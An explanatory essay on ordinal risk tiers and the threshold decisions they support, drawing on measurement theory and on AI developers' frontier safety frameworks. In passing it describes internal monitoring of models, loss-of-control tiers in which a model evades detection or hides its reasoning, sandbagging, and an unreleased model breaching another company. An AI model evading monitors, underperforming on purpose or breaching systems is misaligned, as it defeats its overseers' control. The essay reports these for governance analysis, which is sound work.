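# Ordinal risk tiers in AI evaluation and the threshold decisions they can support

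## What does an ordinal risk tier tell you, and what does it leave out?

An ordinal risk tier is a ranked category that developers and evaluators assign to an AI system, a hazard or a single incident. Typical labels run from Low to Critical, or from Tier 1 to Tier 3. AI companies use these tiers when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs first.

Suppose an evaluation report rates a new model High for cybersecurity risk, on a scale where the next tier up is Critical. The reader learns that the evaluators rate the model above anything at Medium and below anything at Critical, but not how far above or below. High could be slightly worse than Medium or a thousand times worse, and the label would be the same. Two models rated High may also differ in how dangerous they are, because each tier covers a range.

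### Risk and expected harm

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be. The usual way to combine them into one number is expected harm, *p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i* and *hᵢ* is the size of its harm. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of an incident that costs $1 million and a 1% chance of one that costs $100 million. Its expected harm is $0.1 million plus $1 million, or $1.1 million, most of it from the less likely incident. Some people would weigh the $100 million outcome more heavily than this sum does. But the sum has a unit, so "this release is twice as bad as that one" has a definite meaning.

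A risk tier doesn't include the unit used to measure harm, such as dollars. Someone chooses the cut points, the values at which one tier ends and the next begins. With cut points at $1 million and $10 million, releases with expected harms of $1.1 million and $9 million share the middle tier, while a release at $0.9 million falls into the tier below, despite being much closer to the $1.1 million release. A reader who knows these cut points can recover a range of dollars from the tier. But evaluators of AI systems often define cut points by what a model can do or help someone do, which doesn't give the reader a range of harm.

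Tiers based on capability rank models by what they can do. A more capable model may still carry less expected harm if it has few users or strong safeguards, so inferring more harm from a higher tier requires a separate argument.

### Stevens's four scales

Psychologists had the same difficulty with ratings of sensation. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure sensations such as how loud a sound seems. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, which used as its test case a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed using the word for any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and classifying scales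 by how far one can change the numerals without losing anything they represent.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Changes that lose nothing | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Identity and order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, judged by which scratches which |
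| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length or weight |

The Celsius row is the one that confuses people. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the scale's zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are 68° and 50°. You can still compare differences. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

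Moving from an ordinal scale to an interval scale requires a procedure for comparing differences. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, illustrates this with a column of mercury. Carrying the column from room to room shows only that a living room is warmer than a fridge and a fridge is warmer than a freezer. A ruler held against the glass shows that the column drops 5 mm between the living room and the fridge and a further 10 mm between the fridge and the freezer. If mercury expands evenly with temperature, the second temperature difference is twice the first. This comparison depends on the ruler and the assumption about mercury, and a list of tier names provides no equivalent of either.

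Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that language model evaluation already uses several types of scale. Asking raters whether one text follows from another gives nominal data, asking them to score a summary's fluency from 1 to 5 gives ordinal data, and automatic measures of text similarity give continuous values. Risk tiers are ordinal, like the fluency scores.

### The recoding test

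An ordinal scale records only order, so its levels can be coded with any numbers that keep that order. In Williams's example, three people rate their satisfaction with life, and their ratings could be coded as 3, 2 and 1 or equally well as 1234, 6 and 0.45. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) gives a similar example, a five-level survey item whose levels could equally well be numbered 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. Such a replacement is an order-preserving recoding, meaning any function *f* for which *f(x) > f(y)* whenever *x > y*.

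A conclusion drawn from tiers alone is therefore safe only if it stays true under every order-preserving recoding. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) gives the general rule, taken from a 1965 paper by Adams and colleagues, that a statement is empirically meaningful for a scale if and only if no permissible change of the scale can alter its truth. The rule applies to statements, which Hand distinguishes from calculations. Converting a set of heights from inches to centimetres changes the average, but it doesn't change whether "the first group is taller on average than the second" is true.

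Two codings of a four-tier scale are enough to expose most unsafe claims.

| Tier | Equal steps | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 1000 |

Both columns of numbers fit the order of the tiers, and the tier names give no reason to prefer either. Each column can be computed from the other, since every number in the middle column is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the number to its right.

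Let system A be in Tier 1 and system B in Tier 2.

- "B is worse than A" survives. The codes are 2 against 1, or 10 against 1, and the definition of *f* guarantees the same result for every other recoding.
- "B is twice as bad as A" fails. The ratio is 2 with equal steps and 10 with tenfold steps.
- "The step from Tier 1 to Tier 2 equals the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3" fails. With equal steps both differences are 1. With tenfold steps they are 9 and 90.

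If a claim fails under even one coding, that is enough to reject it, but a claim that holds in both columns still needs the general argument. A rejected claim may still be true. For example, B may really be twice as bad as A, but the tiers can't establish that, so anyone who claims it needs other evidence.

People often assume that the steps between tiers are equal, though they rarely say so. Suppose a developer can add only one new safeguard, which would lower either one model from Tier 4 to Tier 3 or another from Tier 2 to Tier 1. Both options are "a reduction of one tier", but with tenfold steps the first removes 900 units and the second removes 9. Half-tiers have the same problem. Stevens warned that on an ordinal scale even finding the midpoint of a category by linear interpolation is not strictly proper. An evaluator who reports "Tier 2.5" presumably means halfway between Tiers 2 and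 3. With tenfold steps, those tiers are 10 and 100 units, and the halfway point is 55, which corresponds to about 2.74 in the equal-steps column.

An ordinal tier still supports some useful statements, such as "this model is at or above Tier 3". That is enough for a threshold decision, which depends only on whether a case is above or below a stated level.

A numerical test result often doesn't avoid these problems, and Hand uses hunger to illustrate why. An experimenter can measure hunger by the amount of food an animal eats, which is on a ratio scale. But the logarithm of that amount is just as good a measure of hunger, so the amount measures hunger on an ordinal scale at best. The same reasoning applies to a count of hacking tasks that a model completes. A model that completes forty tasks does not necessarily pose twice the risk of one that completes twenty.

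### The dispute over Stevens's rule

Stevens argued from his classification that medians and percentiles suit ordinal data, while means and standard deviations require at least an interval scale. He conceded that researchers who broke this rule often got "fruitful results", and said the error depended on how unequal the scale's steps were. Others were stricter. According to Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, textbooks began to print charts matching each scale type to its "appropriate" tests, and some statistical software refused to run an analysis until the user changed the declared scale.

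The best-known attack on the rule is a comic story in Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor sells shirt numbers to university football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low, and the professor consults a statistician. The statistician finds that all the numbers put into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. He divides the difference of 4 by 16, multiplies by the square root of 1,600, and gets 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a population of any shape, random sampling would produce a value that extreme less than once in a hundred times, so somebody has very probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that no one may add or divide shirt numbers, because they are only names. The statistician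 replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

The story is funny and the calculation is correct. If Stevens's rule forbids it, so much the worse for the rule.

Velleman and Wilkinson add that data have no fixed scale type. The right type, they argue, depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. At a conference reception, the organisers handed out raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and drew number 126. One guest checked whether it matched her ticket, which is a nominal use, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats the number as a count. One of the authors, who held ticket 56, concluded that he had come too early to win, which is an ordinal use. With data on the rate of arrivals, he could have used the 70-ticket gap to estimate how much longer he should have waited. They also discuss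 the statistician John Tukey's complaint that measurements on a slightly faulty interval scale still hold a good deal of information about distances, which an analyst throws away by reducing them to ranks.

Tukey's complaint partly applies to risk tiers, because an evaluator who has evidence about the gaps between tiers should use it. But that evidence has to exist, and Velleman and Wilkinson do not suggest otherwise. They advise analysing the data first and then checking whether the conclusion requires a scale that the data can reasonably support. For tiers, that check is the recoding test, done after the analysis instead of before it.

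Lord's story is a weaker counterexample than it looks. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) argue that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine rather than the players. Shirt numbers only name players, but the average of the numbers a machine gives out measures how biased it is towards low numbers. They show that this bias has the structure of an interval scale, because mixing the output of two machines evenly gives a mean halfway between their two means. The statistician therefore followed Stevens's rule after all. Zand Scholten and Borsboom also report that Lord, in a rarely cited 1954 follow-up, agreed that anyone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a property that has only order should use methods that rely only on order.

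In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) distinguishes conclusions about numerical ratings from conclusions about the attribute they are meant to measure. In his example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men's answers average 3.2 and the women's 2.1, and a standard test finds the difference statistically significant. She may conclude that the two sets of answers differ without any theory of measurement. Whether men and women differ in how satisfied they are, or in what they will go on to do, is a separate question. Mayo-Wilson shows that an inference from the numbers to the underlying attribute is mathematically valid if the claim about the attribute does not depend on the choice of units and the numbers are a permissible scale for it. For risk tiers, a claim about differences in harm therefore follows if the tier numbers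 rise linearly with harm. He also shows that these conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, if every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team has the faster average time even if nobody recorded the times.

The critics are right that arithmetic on tier numbers is always possible and sometimes informative. An evaluator can legitimately report that two models received different tier numbers. But the people who decide on a release usually want to know about harm, and Stevens's caution applies in full to conclusions about harm.

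Researchers still analyse ordinal data in different ways. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers that analysed such data, all from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction. Among 257 tests for differences across several groups or factors, they counted 71 uses of analysis of variance on the raw scores, which treats the steps as equal, and 126 uses of two common rank-based tests. They report that current disagreement is mostly about totals and averages over many survey items. Researchers largely agree that methods assuming equal steps are inappropriate for single items, and a tier that an evaluator assigns to a model in one overall judgement looks much more like a single item than a total.

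## Which tiers do AI evaluation reports use, and what does each one trigger?

AI developers use three kinds of tiers. A capability tier describes what a model can do or help someone do. A residual-risk tier describes the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. A severity level describes a single output, action or incident, such as an AI agent deleting files it had no permission to delete.

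A model can rank high on one of these and low on another. Suppose a model could teach a beginner to make a known pathogen, but its developer offers it only to ten vetted laboratories. Its capability tier is high, but the residual risk may be small. A careless laboratory could still cause a severe incident.

Reports often use the same word for different kinds of rating. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, on 5 November 2026 and rated it "Critical". According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company had also sent 304 "critical" findings to the maintainers of Linux. "Critical" is a capability tier for the model and a severity level for the Linux flaws. Neither rating measures the residual risk of offering the model to a small group of vetted customers.

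### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability levels, High and Critical, for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at High would "significantly increase existing risk vectors", meaning that it makes a known route to severe harm easier or more common. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. OpenAI dropped the labels Low and Medium in this version because they had played no operational part in its work.

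OpenAI applies the two levels to three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories.

| Category | High | What High triggers | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
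| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new attack strategies given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Fully automates AI research and development |

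High therefore triggers different duties in different categories. Cybersecurity has an extra duty because a model that can hack might also get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it, even if OpenAI never releases the model. High triggers the least in self-improvement, where OpenAI treats it mainly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at Critical.

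If a model reaches the Critical tier in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This applies whether or not the company plans to release the model.

Only one of the six definitions includes a numerical rate. A model can reach Critical in self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. This rate measures the speed of research, not the amount of harm.

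OpenAI also watches five areas, called Research Categories, that have no High or Critical level. They include nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. An area gets levels only if its risk meets five criteria, including that evaluators can measure capabilities that closely track the potential harm. An area may therefore lack levels because nobody yet knows how to test for its risk.

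### How a model gets its level

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that a model may have reached a level. The testers try to draw out everything a capable attacker could, so they use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The rating therefore reflects what the model can do without one of its main protections.

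The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than using a formula to convert scores into levels.

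A separate Safeguards Report covers residual risk. It lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, matches each with safeguards, and gives evidence of how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or conclude that they are insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

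This second judgement has no named levels. The safeguards either "sufficiently minimize" the risk or they don't, and OpenAI has attached no number to "sufficiently". The published levels therefore determine how much protection OpenAI must consider, but the model's release depends on an unquantified judgement about residual risk.

The judgement can also change when the model hasn't, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first determine that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI could then require weaker safeguards for a model than for an equally capable predecessor, even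 though both are rated High.

### What Critical has meant in practice

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so that level does not rule out release. The level did change how OpenAI handled the model internally. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all internal use with tool access, and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. It broadened internal access only after a period of restricted use.

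OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded when it judged in August that Astra might be at Critical. OpenAI was already monitoring training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models used tools, and it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

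The same post shows that some work can continue under a "halt further development" requirement. Some Astra training and evaluation met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them into more secure environments. The framework allows this because the halt required at Critical lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

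OpenAI also restricted access, saying shortly before the launch that only a group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Such restrictions lower residual risk but do not change the capability tier.

### The three tiers of the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI has a second set of tiers, written for regulators, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

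The cybersecurity ladder has these three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources". It also covers "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods of attack.
- Tier 2 covers "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The model removes bottlenecks that stop them from attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.
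- Tier 3 covers a model that, with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack from "only a high-level desired goal".

Tier 1 covers both models that add nothing to a web search and models that give real help to working criminals. OpenAI's examples for the tier include generic questions about how attacks work, coordinated campaigns against several organisations, and advice that helps attackers stay active for longer.

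The ladders for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN) and for loss of control follow the same pattern.

| Tier | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Meaningful help for people with basic training in creating known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade several methods of detection |
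| 3 | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide from monitoring of its actions and reasoning |

Despite the label, a model's CBRN tier is almost no guide to whether it could help with a nuclear weapon. Tier 2 concerns biological and chemical threats, and the examples in Tier 3 are biological. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

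Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The tiers combine skill at long tasks with skill at deception, with no rule for placing a model that is strong in one and weak in the other.

OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. It says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. It had already left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework because the risk did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm.

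In OpenAI's governance framework, the Tier 3 definitions for cybersecurity and CBRN match the Preparedness Framework's Critical definitions almost word for word, and the Tier 2 definition for CBRN matches its High definition. The governance framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because OpenAI uses nearly the same capability definitions for such different amounts of harm, the tier doesn't indicate which amount to expect.

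The governance framework also does not tie any tier to an action. OpenAI reviews the tier for each hazard, considers how likely and how large the harm could be and how good the safeguards are, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. If it judges the remaining risk acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Otherwise, it does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk.

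A Tier 3 model may be deployable when a Tier 2 model is not, depending on their safeguards. To find out what OpenAI must do at Tier 3 for cybersecurity, a reader has to look up the matching Critical level in the other document. Most of the loss-of-control tiers have no matching level there.

### Severity levels for single incidents

OpenAI handles incidents under a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. When someone reports a possible incident, or automated monitoring detects one, staff decide whether it qualifies and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams. They decide separately whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The governance framework describes this procedure but does not name the severity levels.

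OpenAI described one severity trigger in some detail in August 2026. Its monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

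This is the simplest kind of threshold decision, because staff need to know only whether the alert is in the top category, and the rule specifies what to do if they are still unsure. The decision applies to one activity for as long as the problem lasts, whereas a capability tier governs how OpenAI handles a model throughout development and use.

Severity can affect the other judgements. For models covered by the EU AI Act, a serious incident may undermine OpenAI's grounds for calling the residual risk acceptable, in which case the company has to reassess the risk and update its report on the model. OpenAI also compares models by how often monitors flag "higher-severity" misbehaviour, which turns severity levels for single actions into a statistic about the whole model.

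### The unfinished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI company Hugging Face, and as Astra approached the Critical tier.

OpenAI appears not to have published the new version of its framework by mid-November, so the April 2025 text seems to be the latest available. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It was still using the old labels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, after rating the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber High. OpenAI said in the April 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached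 Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that tier before the update.

OpenAI's recent posts suggest where the rewrite may be heading. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. At every stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access to other systems. It also wants to build towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk a system poses. Both changes would put more weight on residual risk. A capability tier would still help show how much protection a model needs, but OpenAI would have to argue separately that the protection is good enough.

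### The EU code and other developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) commits the companies that sign it to defining measurable tiers in advance for the main systemic risks. The tiers are based on a model's capabilities, though companies may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Companies then use the tiers in deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

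A company can meet the code's requirement that tiers be "measurable" by showing how evaluators would tell that a model had crossed into Tier 3. It does not have to show how much worse Tier 3 is than Tier 2, so the tiers can satisfy the code and remain purely ordinal.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons that serve as capability tiers. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic also rates residual risk in words such as "very low", but the distance between "very low" and "low" is not fixed.

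Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. In the September 2025 version, most risk areas, including harmful manipulation, had one or two such levels. Reaching one triggers security measures and a review of the safety case before external release. Google DeepMind calls every threshold "critical", whereas OpenAI uses the word only for its top level.

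Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 that ties its tiers to actions more directly. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks what they consider intolerable risk. The lines separate three zones. Developers can deploy with routine monitoring in the green zone, need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment in the yellow zone, and should suspend deployment or development in the red zone.

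| System | Object tiered | Levels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability | 2: High and Critical | High requires security controls and, in two of three categories, further safeguards. Critical halts development until OpenAI specifies suitable protections |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Capability | 3 each for cybersecurity, CBRN and loss of control | None directly; the tier informs the decision on residual risk |
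| OpenAI, deployment decision | Residual risk | 2 in effect: acceptable or not | Deployment may proceed, or OpenAI must add safeguards first |
| OpenAI, internal monitoring | Severity of one activity | A highest-priority alert above other alerts | Staff should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly capability | Set by each company, with at least one not yet reached | The tier informs the decision on whether risk is acceptable |
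| Anthropic, chemical and biological thresholds | Capability | 2: CB-1 and CB-2 | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Capability | 1 or 2 in most areas of risk | Security measures and a safety-case review before external release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Risk | 3: green, yellow and red | Routine deployment, controlled deployment, or suspension |

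## When is a tier enough to decide whether to deploy?

A tier is enough when every case in it calls for the same decision. Suppose a developer will deploy a model if its expected harm h is at most some limit h*, and will hold it back otherwise. The evaluators report only a tier, which covers all the values of h between two cut points. A rule based on the tier alone makes the same decision for all of those values, so it is right for all of them only if they lie on the same side of h*. This is true of every tier only if h* is a cut point.

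For example, a scale might have three tiers of expected harm: below $1 million, $1 million to $100 million, and above $100 million. The developer's limit might be $10 million.

| Expected harm | Tier | Right decision | If the developer deploys all of Tier 2 | If the developer holds back all of Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Deploy | Right | Right |
| 2 | 2 | Deploy | Right | Wrong |
| 80 | 2 | Hold back | Wrong | Right |
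| 500 | 3 | Hold back | Right | Right |

Knowing that a model is in Tier 1 or Tier 3 is enough to decide whether to deploy it. Tier 2 includes both a model at 2 and a model at 80, so any single rule for the tier is wrong for one of them. Holding back the whole tier is safe because the developer deploys nothing above the limit, but it also rules out the model at 2, which is within the limit. Deploying the whole tier means accepting risk up to ten times the limit.

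Moving the upper cut point from 100 to 10 fixes the scale. The model at 2 stays in Tier 2, the model at 80 moves to Tier 3, and "deploy up to Tier 2" is now right every time. (A model at exactly 10 belongs in Tier 2, because the limit allows it.) If the developer also had a use for the old cut point, such as a limit of 100 for models it offers only to vetted customers, the tiers no longer show whether a model meets that limit. Three tiers have two cut points, so they can match at most two limits.

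To decide whether a model's risk level h is at most the limit h*, the developer doesn't need to know how far apart the two are. Recoding both with an order-preserving function *f* doesn't change the decision, because h is at most h* exactly when *f*(h) is at most *f*(h*). This assumes that evaluators put each model in its correct tier, which is hard to do near a cut point.

### When the tier measures capability

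*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm. A developer using such tiers can place a cut point directly at h*, the limit on expected harm. But most AI developers use capability tiers, which place the cut point on a scale of capability, and two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of h*.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to connect the two scales. A company first decides how much risk it would accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the cut point. The company also uses the risk model to identify safeguards that would keep the risk below the limit.

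At the time, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Unless a company states its h*, an outsider can't check whether any cut point matches it.

A scheme may deliberately include a middle tier that does not settle the decision. This does no harm as long as nobody uses that tier alone to decide. In the British nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A plant at 1 in 100,000 falls in between, so the decision needs another criterion, such as whether the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

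### Rules that need only the order

The simplest rule of this kind is a ceiling, such as "deploy only if no domain is above Tier 2". The equivalent for OpenAI's levels would be "no domain above High". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the levels for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the blogger thezvi quotes those for two newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement | "No domain above High" |
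|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High | Passes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High | Fails |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High | Fails |

OpenAI has no such rule and released all three models. But anyone who adopted the rule would get these results whatever numbers they used to code the levels.

Under a ceiling, a model can't be released if its risk in any domain is above the limit, however low its risk is elsewhere. Evaluators compare each domain with its limit separately, so they don't need to know whether High in biology is as bad as High in cybersecurity. They would need to know how the domains compare if they ranked models by their worst domain. For example, ranking a model that is Critical only in cybersecurity as worse than one that is High in every domain assumes that Critical in one domain outweighs High in the others.

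The veto can also allow too much harm in total. Suppose each of three domains has a limit of 10 and a model has an expected harm of 8 in each. The model passes all three checks with a total of 24. To limit the total, the developer has to add up amounts of harm, which tiers don't provide. The worst-domain rule suits a developer that considers a certain level of risk in one domain, such as biology, unacceptable regardless of everything else.

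Using only the worst domain's tier has another drawback. Once one domain reaches the top tier, the result doesn't change when a second does. thezvi tentatively doubted that the GPT-6.2 models belonged at Critical for biology, and said he would worry more if they were not already Critical in cybersecurity. That is reasonable to the extent that protections added for cybersecurity also work against biological misuse. Where they don't, a second domain at Critical needs its own response. OpenAI's framework allows for this by attaching duties to each category separately.

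A table that assigns safeguards to each tier also works without knowing the gaps between tiers, because staff only have to look up the right row. But each safeguard must be strong enough for the most harmful model in its tier. In the earlier example, the middle tier runs from 1 to 100 and the limit is 10. A safeguard that removes 90% of the harm is enough for the whole tier, because it brings even a model at 100 down to 10. A safeguard that removes 80% brings a model at 40 down to 8 but leaves a model at 80 at 16, which is over the limit. So a strong enough safeguard can make a badly placed cut point usable, provided someone has estimated both the top of the tier and the strength of the safeguard.

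### Trade-offs that need the gaps

Suppose a developer can release one of two models. Model A is in Tier 3 for cybersecurity and Tier 1 for biology, while Model B is in Tier 2 for both. Choosing A means accepting more cyber risk in return for less biological risk. The obvious way to compare the models is to replace the tiers with numbers and add them up.

| Codes for Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
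|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1, 10, 100 | 101 | 20 | B |
| 1, 9, 10 | 11 | 18 | A |

All three codings preserve the order of the tiers, yet together they support every possible answer. The developer could also code the two domains differently, which would make the result even more arbitrary. To choose between A and B by total harm, the developer needs evidence about how much harm each tier represents.

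If a developer instead deploys whenever the benefit exceeds the harm, the benefit replaces h* as the threshold, and it differs between models. In the 1-to-100 tier, a model with benefits worth 200 is worth deploying because its harm can't exceed 100, and a model with benefits worth 0.5 isn't because its harm is at least 1. If the benefits are worth 50, the tier isn't enough to decide, because the harm could be higher or lower. Moving the cut point to 50 would fix this for that model, but not for a later one with benefits worth 30.

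Even the two easy cases require known cut points in the same unit as the benefits. In a memo that grew out of a meeting of experts, Caputo and colleagues report that the benefits of AI releases are still difficult to estimate. They suggest that quantitative tiers could make it easier to compare benefits with risks. If benefits were described only as "large" or "moderate", the developer would have ordinal labels for both risks and benefits, and no common unit for comparing them.

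Dividing a safety budget needs the gaps as well. It is tempting to spend on the highest tier first, and often that will be right. But suppose the money will pay for only one of these two projects:

- A cybersecurity project that lowers expected harm from 150 to 130. The risk starts and ends in Tier 3.
- A biosecurity project that lowers expected harm from 60 to 5. The risk starts and ends in Tier 2.

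The biosecurity project removes 55 units and the cybersecurity project removes 20, though the cybersecurity project addresses the higher tier. A developer that looked only at tier changes would conclude that neither project had any effect. Caputo and colleagues say that quantitative measures of severity and likelihood let managers create "risk budgets", which balance safety against cost across development and deployment. Managers can't create these budgets from tiers if the gaps between the tiers are unknown.

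### What a drop from Tier 3 to Tier 2 leaves out

Caputo and colleagues describe safeguards that a developer applies to push a system into a lower tier. If a developer reports that its safeguards moved a model from Tier 3 to Tier 2, that doesn't show how much risk they removed. Even on the same three-tier scale, the move could reflect a large or a small reduction.

| Harm before safeguards | Harm after safeguards | Harm removed | Change of tier |
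|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99 | 2 | 3 to 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9,998 | 3 to 2 |
| 99 | 2 | 97 | None |

The safeguards in the last row removed almost 50 times as much harm as those in the first, without changing the tier. A drop of one tier guarantees only that harm fell. A drop from Tier 3 to Tier 1 guarantees that it fell by more than 99, because it must have crossed all of Tier 2, but readers can work out that figure only if the developer has published the cut points.

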